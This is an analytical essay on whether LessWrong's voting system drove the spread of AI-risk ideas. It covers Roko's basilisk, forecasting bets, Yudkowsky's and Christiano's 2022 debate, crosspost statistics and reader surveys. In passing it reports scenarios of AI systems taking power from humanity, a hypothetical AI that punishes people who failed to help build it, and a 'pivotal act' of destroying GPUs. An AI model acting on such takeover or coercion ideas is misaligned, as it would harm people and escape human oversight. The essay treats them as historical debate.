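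The same message suggests that Dai's ideas would have found readers without LessWrong. Many people at the Singularity Institute had followed his list for years, and the Institute had recently invited him to a small workshop on decision theory. He had been posting to technical mailing lists since 1994, according to Timelines Wiki. Yudkowsky had a decision theory that people kept discussing, and Dai wrote his post partly because he had given up waiting for him to publish it.

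Threaded comments probably helped the subject more than votes did. Dai built his theory partly from ideas that other users had raised in comments, and a long technical exchange is hard to follow on a mailing list. Na and DeDeo found that comments on utility functions and agents scored lower than those on any other topic they reported.

Practical AI research got less attention. In reply to Kaj Sotala's December 2010 question about careers, *Best career models for doing research?*, one commenter wrote that most people on LessWrong seemed mostly unaware of two decades of progress in statistical machine learning and cognitive science. When asked for details, the commenter gave a long reading list. Readers needed a good deal of mathematics before they could read those papers, whereas they could follow Dai's argument with patience and some logic.

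The software could have added to this imbalance, since people rarely vote on posts they can't follow. A simpler explanation is that machine learning researchers already had journals, conferences and colleagues, so they had little reason to write for a blog. Reading the whole list would not have prepared people for the rise of neural networks either, because most of it concerned methods based on Bayesian statistics and only a little concerned the kind of neural network that soon overtook them.

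### Roko's deleted post

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument that combined these ideas about prediction with the hope of building a benevolent AI. Such an AI would want to have been built sooner. It could not change the past, but people might work harder to build it if they expected it to punish anyone who had known about it and failed to help. Roko argued that the AI might therefore commit itself to such punishments. Anyone who read the argument would then know enough to become a target. According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, Roko meant it as a reason not to build such an AI.

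A serious weakness in the argument is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it exists, because they would already have helped or failed to help. Yudkowsky made this objection himself and also doubted that anyone could know enough about a future AI for its threat to work. But Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that someone might find a version that worked. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years.

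Users were still arguing about the ban in December, in the comments on Sotala's question. One found that their comment had disappeared without notice, and another called it creepy that people didn't know they were being censored. A defender of the ban pointed out that nobody could debate whether an idea was dangerous without spreading it, since anyone who understood the reasons would already know the idea. A critic answered that Yudkowsky could be honest but mistaken, and that the community was better placed to find his mistakes. The defender thought one banned post did less harm than all the worrying about it.

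The commenters also didn't agree about where Roko had gone wrong. One said that the refutation they remembered depended on distinguishing blackmail from ordinary bargaining, which they didn't know how to do formally. This was a real problem in decision theory, and the ban made it harder to work on openly.

On 10 December a user published a protest called "How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours". The post has a score of −75, so its author lost at least 75 points from it, and the title suggests that they had already lost about 100 that day. Some of the protest was alarming in itself, so voters were not necessarily punishing dissent. One user said they had promised to increase the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% if the site censored anything, and claimed to have done it.

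The idea is now known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its stare. It spread beyond LessWrong after the post was deleted. Voting can't explain this, because deletion had removed the post from the site's rankings. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The musician Grimes referred to it in a video in 2015, and in 2018 a joke about it brought her and Elon Musk together.

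The ban gave journalists a good story about a forbidden idea on a website devoted to rational thought. Prohibition alone doesn't explain the basilisk's fame, since most deleted comments are forgotten and the much broader ban of 2009 got almost no attention outside the site. The 2009 ban had an announced end date, and nobody claimed that its subjects would harm people who read about them. The basilisk also drew attention because the idea was horrifying and celebrities took an interest in it. Gwern remarked that only a few LessWrong users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, so the ban gave outsiders a misleading picture of what people on the site believed about AI.

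### From "What 2026 looks like" to AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like" for a workshop where people described possible futures in detail. He told the story of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026, trying to make each year follow plausibly from the last. This forced him to predict many specific events, whereas a forecast of when AI will reach human level can be vague about what happens before then.

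According to LessWrong, the top four places in the site's review of 2021 went to essays on evidence, reputation and pricing favours, and to a technical report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Kokotajlo's forecast was not among them, so a good result in the review was not what made it known outside the community.

Kokotajlo's later career gave it a wider audience. He left OpenAI in 2024, criticized the company publicly, and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from doing so. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Like the earlier post, it describes the future as a dated story, but in much more detail. Politicians and newspapers discussed it.

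LessWrong probably helped bring the team together. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, made his early reputation on the site. Two others, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, published a guide to technical alignment research there in August 2022, which has 413 points on GreaterWrong. The site gave the three a shared audience and let them read each other's work for years before they collaborated.

But AI also advanced quickly after 2021, which made an old forecast of rapid progress look impressive and a new one worth reading. If progress had stalled, few people would remember the old forecast, however much karma it received. Other users also wrote stories about the future of AI, and a fair assessment would have to include the ones that turned out to be wrong.

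### A popular bet that lost

In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated and feared it would provoke a hasty response. They offered to bet up to $1,000 against the claim in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*.

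They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal for an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, high scores on several benchmarks, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher, and a training run costing $1 billion. They offered to bet that AI would reach at most one of these by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour. Two people accepted, one staking $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet and the other staking $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 bet. The second stake made sense only for someone more than 75% sure of winning.

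When one user said that people got further on LessWrong by supporting concerns about AI than by dismissing them, another pointed out that the bet had more than three times the score of any other post from the same day. This is a useful counterexample, but many readers may have upvoted the willingness to bet rather than the opinion behind it. A moderator put the post on the front page because they were very excited about bets on AI timelines.

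The post that had prompted the bet stayed in the less visible personal section, and a critic complained that this had given the sceptics a boost in karma. Another moderator admitted it was strange to treat the two posts differently, but thought the first was mostly about community politics and the second about facts. The first post had a score of around 140 when Barnett and Besiroglu began writing. Its author then retracted it as unconstructive and accepted the 2026 bet.

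Several people said the bet did not test the disagreement. Someone who gave a 30% chance to dangerous AI by 2029 had no reason to accept odds that required 75% confidence in a different set of events. A person who expected disaster would also have little use for money paid afterwards. Even if the world survived, the person betting on 2030 could gain only 33% in nearly eight years, a return one critic thought worse than an index fund's.

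Barnett and Besiroglu lost the bet anyway. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, two years before the earlier deadline. One of their milestones was a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI had previously scored 6.9%. In June 2022, about two months after they offered the bet, a Google model passed 50%. Barnett then looked through the problems himself, found that many were simple, and realised that he had relied on other people's descriptions of their difficulty. He later called the bet "really bad in hindsight" and was surprised that more people hadn't wanted to take it.

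The losing side had therefore written the more popular post, and the author of the warning had withdrawn theirs. This is evidence against treating a high score as a sign that a forecast is right. The result doesn't settle the larger argument, though. Barnett had always thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, and he expected to lose the 2030 version even when he offered it.

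### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2022

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which he described as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". In 43 points, he explained why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI. Researchers would therefore have to train it to be safe while it is still weak, and hope that the training still works when it becomes dangerous.

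He thought building only weak AI would not solve the problem, because someone else would soon build a stronger one. The first careful developers would have to use their AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else from doing so. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he did not advocate this. He thought any AI able to do something so drastic would itself be dangerous.

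Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began with 19 points of agreement, including that AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity and that there might be no clear warning. He disagreed mainly about how hard this would be to prevent.

Christiano accepted that people had to get the first critical attempt right, but he thought experiments on weaker systems could teach them a lot beforehand. Yudkowsky had also said that weaker systems would provide information, so they disagreed about how much of it would still apply to stronger ones. Christiano expected AI to become useful for safety research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check what such an AI proposed, but Christiano argued that checking an answer is much easier than finding it in almost every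 field. Christiano also rejected the idea of a single pivotal act because he thought many smaller contributions could reduce the danger.

He repeatedly called Yudkowsky overconfident, and said people like himself would probably have beaten Yudkowsky on many predictions if Yudkowsky had made concrete ones over the previous decade. Yudkowsky did predict that physicists would fail to find the Higgs boson, but they found it in 2012.

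The two posts are the highest-scoring from 2022. GreaterWrong lists Yudkowsky's at 929 points and 708 comments, and Christiano's at 898 points and 223 comments. Voters scored a detailed criticism of the founder almost as highly as the founder's own post.

However, Christiano was an insider. He had a doctorate in learning theory and had run the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models (Filan, 2021). Less prominent critics got fewer points. "Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?" appeared a week after Yudkowsky's post and has 136 points, and "My disagreements with 'AGI ruin: A List of Lethalities'" has 36. The second came out more than two years later, when few people were still following the argument, so its low score doesn't show that readers voted only on the author's reputation. A response from DeepMind's alignment team has 395 points.

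Style may have mattered too. In *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, someone who shared Christiano's post on the Effective Altruism Forum preferred it to anything else on the subject but noted that it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's. On LessWrong, another reader feared that most people would conclude from Yudkowsky's post that they should keep quiet about their own ideas because they weren't him. If so, the post's high score would have spread a discouraging message to more of the newcomers the field needed.

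The disagreement predates these posts. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had debated some of the same questions in a private chat and published the transcripts, so votes didn't influence the debate while it was going on. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* puts most people in AI companies' safety groups on Christiano's side, but their later agreement doesn't show that his post persuaded them. He had led such a group himself, and its work already included experiments on existing systems.

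### A second look at the posts of 2022

A less biased way to choose cases is to take a whole year's posts and see which ones people still valued later. LessWrong's yearly review makes this possible. The first six posts in the review of 2022, as LessWrong reported them, had very different scores:

| Place in the review | Post | Score | Place by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 929 | 1 |
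| 2 | "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | 354 | 24 (tied) |
| 3 | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 898 | 2 |
| 4 | "Let's think about slowing down AI" | 551 | 5 |
| 5 | "Reward is not the optimization target" | 375 | 18 |
| 6 | "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" | 310 | 34 |

In the second post, published on the evening of April Fool's Day in California, Yudkowsky announced that humanity would probably not survive advanced AI and should at least try to fail with more dignity. The post drew 546 comments, and a reply, "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs", has 280 points. Some readers may have withheld an upvote because they were unsure whether he was serious or thought the message harmful. By the time of the review, readers knew he was serious and had seen how often people referred to the post.

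"What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" argued that people who feared AI should do far more to stop companies from building it. It has the third-highest karma score of the year, 679 points, but did not finish in the top six in the year's review. Voters seem to have preferred "Let's think about slowing down AI", a later and longer treatment of a similar idea, which came fourth. The idea did not fade, and many more people were calling for a pause the next year.

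*2019 review voting results* reports a similar mismatch in the first two reviews, with little correlation in either year between a post's score and its review result. The LessWrong team was pleased, because a review that only repeated the scores would not have been worth the effort.

Scores can still help predict which ideas will last even if the correlation among reviewed posts is weak. Posts reach the final vote only if people remember and nominate them, and people are more likely to remember posts that scored well. Suppose that posts with 200 points and posts with 400 are equally likely to be valuable, and that both are ten times as likely to be valuable as posts with 5. If nearly all the nominated posts have at least 200 points, there will be little correlation between score and value among them.

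More than 4,700 posts from 2022 received no preliminary vote in the review. To find out whether LessWrong voters overlooked good ideas among them, someone would have to draw a random sample, hide the scores and authors' names, and ask people who know the subject which ideas had proved right.

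## Comparisons with other forums and rival explanations

Nobody has run a second LessWrong with the same people and no votes, which would directly measure the effect of the site's software. Two comparisons can partly substitute for this experiment. The Effective Altruism Forum has nearly the same software but different readers, and several of LessWrong's best-known writers also wrote in places without voting.

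### The same posts on two forums

Authors can publish a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum at the same time. The text is then identical and the software nearly so (users of both sites have even had the same dispute about weighted votes), which leaves the readers as the likeliest source of any difference in score. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Mikolaj Kniejski compared the scores of 189 such posts from March to September 2025. He sorted them by subject and estimated how many points each kind earned on LessWrong for every 100 points on the other forum:

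| Subject | Posts | LessWrong points per 100 on the other forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI: risks, predictions and scenarios | 71 | 150 |
| AI: careers, hiring and other practical matters | 31 | 97 |
| AI: news and facts | 32 | 80 |
| How to choose causes and do the most good | 24 | 42 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 34 |

The differences between rows are more useful than the figures themselves, because LessWrong may have more voters or heavier votes, which would raise every figure. The ratio of a post's score on LessWrong to its score on the other forum was more than four times as high for posts about AI risks or scenarios as for posts about animal welfare or biosecurity. The ratio for posts about AI risks or scenarios was also nearly twice that for factual posts about AI, so LessWrong's readers seem to have particularly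 liked speculation about AI. LessWrong's front page may have helped the posts on rationality, which the site's team had planned to favour over those on AI.

Kniejski warned about two weaknesses. One is that his model assumes a post with no points on one forum would have none on the other. Suppose instead that every shared post gets 20 points on LessWrong from people who upvote almost anything, plus 0.8 points for each point on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Posts with 20 and 100 points on the EA Forum would have 36 and 100 on LessWrong, and the model would estimate 103 LessWrong points per 100 EA Forum points. Posts with 10 and 20 points on the EA Forum would have 28 and 36 on LessWrong, and the estimate would be 200. LessWrong readers would appear to like the lower-scoring pair almost twice as much, although they had treated all four posts alike.

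Outliers are the other problem. The careers charity 80,000 Hours announced a new YouTube channel in a post that scored 243 on the Effective Altruism Forum and only 54 on LessWrong. The model weights each post by the square of its score on the Effective Altruism Forum, so this announcement counted as much as 65 posts with 30 points each. Removing it brought factual posts closer to the others. The preference for AI over other causes is better supported, since all three kinds of AI post did at least about twice as well as posts on other causes. The real difference in taste may be larger, because authors chose which posts to share. Only 11 of the 189 were about other causes, presumably because their authors expected little interest on LessWrong, and those 11 were probably the best suited to it.

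The highest-scoring posts on the two forums were about very different subjects. In 2022 all ten of the top posts on the Effective Altruism Forum were about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of all karma. Staff said this was because the community was the one subject on which everybody had an opinion. Suppose a forum has 300 readers, of whom 100 care about animals, 100 about global health and 100 about AI, and all 300 care about the forum's own community. If one in five interested readers upvotes a good post, a good post about animals gets 20 points and an equally good one about the community gets 60.

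LessWrong's two top posts in 2022 were Yudkowsky's and Christiano's arguments about whether AI would kill everyone. Vote totals favour whatever subject interests the most readers, and on LessWrong that subject was AI. But 2022 was an unusual year for effective altruists, because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of their major donors, went bankrupt in November. The collapse gave them much to discuss about their own community.

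### The same writers without votes

Yudkowsky and his correspondents had discussed superintelligent AI on the SL4 mailing list for years before LessWrong opened. Kleske's *Rationalists* (2026) dates the list to 2001, while Timelines Wiki dates it to 2000. Neither SL4 nor Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, had votes. The paperclip maximizer also predated LessWrong, by almost six years. The underlying worry goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in an essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable.

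LessWrong's voters didn't select the site's founding ideas about AI. They could affect only which ideas were added later and how many people read any of them.

Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander started in February 2013, suggests that ideas about AI risk could reach a large audience without votes on posts or comments, since it had neither. Alexander often wrote there about progress in AI and the need for safety research. In late 2016, a commenter on Anna Salamon's *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016) wrote that the blog "now dwarfs LW". In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, LessWrong was the second most common place where people had first heard of the movement, and Slate Star Codex was the fourth. *EA Survey 2017 Series How Do People Get Into EA* warns that the survey may have included too many of Alexander's readers.

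But Alexander had made his name on LessWrong, where high scores brought his posts to people who had never heard of him. His blog worked well without votes when he already had a following, but that doesn't show how he would have gained one without LessWrong.

Votes may have made more difference to comments. One person in the 2016 discussion found the comments on Slate Star Codex less consistently good than LessWrong's, citing questions such as "what's falsification?" Another considered the Slate Star Codex comments a perfect illustration of why LessWrong should avoid politics. Slate Star Codex allowed politics and had a bigger and more varied audience, so its lack of votes may not explain the difference.

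### The decline after 2013

Other writers left LessWrong too. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction around 2013, posts became fewer and worse, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been.

The number of writers had stopped growing before then. In *2012 Survey Results*, a report on LessWrong's annual reader survey, 102 respondents had posted on the main site. A year later the survey had over a third more respondents, but only 103 had posted there. The extra karma for main-site posts evidently wasn't enough to attract new writers.

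The voting system was much the same in 2015 as in the site's best years, so it couldn't keep LessWrong active once the most popular writers had left. It may have contributed to the decline in smaller ways, through the penalty for replying to downvoted comments and through mass downvoting.

Salamon thought LessWrong's decline could affect whether humanity survived. She argued that making AI safe required people to think together and build on each other's arguments. They needed one place where everyone could assume the others had read the same posts, and where readers would point out when a writer ignored known evidence. LessWrong used to be that place. By 2016 people were still writing good posts, but on many different sites, and an author could easily overlook a strong objection published elsewhere.

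This gives votes a purpose besides judging quality. Salamon wanted a site where a post with enough upvotes would reliably get readers and replies. Suppose five people meet, and each has read 20 of the year's 100 best posts. If they chose at random, the chance that all five have read a given post is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so they probably have no post in common. If they all read the 20 posts with the highest scores, they have 20 in common, even if those posts are no better than the other 80. A shared ranking can therefore help a discussion even if it is a poor guide to merit. The drawback is that all five have missed the same 80 posts.

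Salamon's readers offered their own explanations for the decline. One blamed Yudkowsky for shaping the site's culture and then leaving without making clear who was in charge. This user also thought the rule against discussing politics had driven Alexander away, and that the site had lost Hanson from the first day by making people publish there. Other explanations were the site's old code and its association with Roko's basilisk.

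Another user blamed newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy without reading the Sequences. Someone replied that regulars were too quick to tell critics to read the Sequences. Critics often did so and found that an earlier reader had raised the same objection in the comments and received no answer. Most of these complaints were about leadership, rules and manners, and few were about scores.

Activity recovered after LessWrong relaunched in late 2017, but too much changed at once to credit the new software alone. The site also had a full-time team, and Yudkowsky returned and published his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there chapter by chapter.

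### Who the readers were and how they arrived

In 2013, 1,636 people answered LessWrong's reader survey. Nearly a quarter of them had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Another 17% had been readers since the days of Overcoming Bias. About two in five had therefore come from places where Yudkowsky was a main attraction and LessWrong's votes played no part. Another 23% had come through links on other blogs, and 15% through friends. Of the respondents, 912 had read all the novel's chapters published by then, and 419 had read all the Sequences.

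At least half of the respondents who reported a karma total had none, and three-quarters had no more than 100 points. Almost half of the respondents only read the site, and over a third had no account and so couldn't vote. So a minority of users decided which posts and comments everyone else was most likely to see. Only 47 respondents, or 3%, gave AI as their profession.

Four years of discussion hadn't made AI most readers' main fear. When they had to choose one global catastrophic risk, 14% chose hostile AI, 23% an engineered pandemic and 15% environmental collapse. The share worried about AI may still have been far higher than among people who had never visited the site, but the survey didn't include such people.

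The survey's organisers also listed the correlations among numerical answers that had less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance. Neither karma nor time spent on the site correlated at that level with any of the probabilities people gave, on subjects from God to global catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the idea that voters rewarded people for holding the right beliefs, because a few users had enormous karma totals, which can hide a pattern among everyone else, and because none of the probabilities was specifically about AI.

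The site's influence on effective altruism is easier to see. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 8.2% in 2020. Some of this fall may reflect growth in the number of people who found the movement in other ways. If LessWrong had introduced 31 of the first 100 effective altruists and 51 of the next 900, its share would have fallen from 31% to 8.2% even though it introduced more people in the later period.

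In 2020, Open Phil, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, surveyed a smaller group of people who worked on humanity's long-term future or might do so. It asked how they had come to the subject. According to the results on the EA Forum, 36% of first encounters with effective altruism or related ideas (79 of 217) involved a friend, partner or other personal contact. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel accounted for a somewhat larger share than in that year's general survey of effective altruists. School and university classes accounted for 4%, more than Slate Star Codex or Nick Bostrom's work.

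The foundation's advisers had suggested the respondents, so the sample favoured people insiders had already noticed. The results also depended on how the analyst classified each story. For example, if a respondent heard about the novel from a friend, loved it and then spent months on LessWrong, the analyst credited the novel.

### The founder, the donors, the book and the machines

The surveys suggest that many people came for Yudkowsky's writing, whatever they thought of the voting. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that many of today's leading safety researchers say they joined the field because of his essays and his novel. The site's decline after he withdrew also supports this explanation. But the site later kept going with much less from him, and he wrote few of its most popular posts of 2025.

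Donors could have spread the same ideas without help from voters. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Phil, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Donors close to effective altruism also pay for many of the programmes that train safety researchers. Unlike karma, a grant lets someone work full-time on an idea for years.

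Some of that money came from people who already knew the site. Karnofsky, who later led Open Phil, had argued with LessWrong's users in 2012. In the 2013 reader survey, 1,191 people reported their yearly donations to Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related charity. The donations totaled about $366,000, but at least three-quarters of these readers gave nothing, so a small number must have given nearly all of it. LessWrong also received grants, and after FTX went bankrupt, FTX's administrators tried to recover about $5 million from the nonprofit that runs the site. Since donors read the posts and paid for the site, their influence is hard to separate from that of its writers.

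The influence of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is easier to separate from LessWrong's because of its date. It appeared in 2014, when LessWrong was in decline, and presented the case for worrying about advanced AI to people who had never read a rationalist blog. According to Transformer, established academics brought the subject to mainstream AI researchers. They included Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. These authors had authority from their universities and publishers that karma could not have given them.

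Few people in Open Phil's survey had first encountered these ideas in Bostrom's own work, but some had encountered them on *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose article on superintelligence drew on his. Bostrom also had some connection to LessWrong, since he had contributed to Overcoming Bias and his institute had sponsored the site.

Progress in AI best explains when interest in the risks grew. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed work on alignment as "very fringe". Applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, then rose about twentyfold in three years. LessWrong users had been voting on posts about AI for over a decade without a comparable rise in interest, so the arrival of powerful language models is a more plausible cause than the voting.

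LessWrong's readers were reacting to the same progress in AI. AI was the greatest fear of one in seven survey respondents in 2013, but it was the subject of more than half of the top posts in 2025. If better AI made people worry more and also made them upvote more posts about it, scores and worry would rise together even if the posts persuaded nobody. But progress doesn't explain why people adopted these particular ideas about the danger. When they began looking for ways to think about it, LessWrong already had hundreds of arguments, many with familiar names and wiki pages.

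### Scholars and journalists on the site's influence

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat several of these causes as parts of one system. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say the group sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* with a university club, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

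In such a system, the student's career doesn't depend much on how a forum counts votes, because the club, the book and the job would still exist if the forum showed a plain list of posts. But a front page sorted by score could affect which papers the student read in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the activities reinforce each other but don't estimate how much each contributes. Their paper appeared in a journal issue that emphasized money more. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports the issue's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

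Transformer calls LessWrong a "de facto gathering place" for many alignment researchers and attributes this largely to speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, while a post on LessWrong can get detailed replies almost at once. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years don't want to wait that long for publication. Any busy forum could have offered quick replies, with or without karma.

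LessWrong may also have slowed the acceptance of its ideas in universities. Krueger wrote there in 2023 that some of the site's unproven claims about AI led established academics to think its users were confident only because they knew so little. He also listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Researchers who could get a quick and friendly response on LessWrong had less reason to learn how to persuade people elsewhere.

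Journalists tend to write about "rationalists" in general and say little about the website. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), a report on a *New York Times* profile of the movement, described the rationalists as geeky but "highly influential". Kleske traces the intellectual origins of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the movement. Even if this is right, it is weak evidence about the effect of votes, because the movement also had shared houses, offices, workshops and friendships. Most of LessWrong's readers had none of these, and 80% of respondents to the 2013 survey had no in-person contact with anyone from the community.

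In September 2026, Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, wrote in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that he was struck by how many prominent people in AI came from rationalist and longtermist circles. His latest example was Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose Twitter thread had just set off a wave of public alarm about AI. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London. Marshall considered the popular versions of the movement's ideas absurd, and he was more doubtful of predictions of disaster because so many of its members made them, though he added that this didn't make AI safe. Readers like him trust an argument about AI risk less if it is connected with rationalists, whatever its score on LessWrong.

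Coxon's warning spread through a site with its own voting system. Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences when their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". Without LessWrong, many of its writers would probably have posted their arguments about AI on Twitter or Reddit, where other readers would have voted on them.
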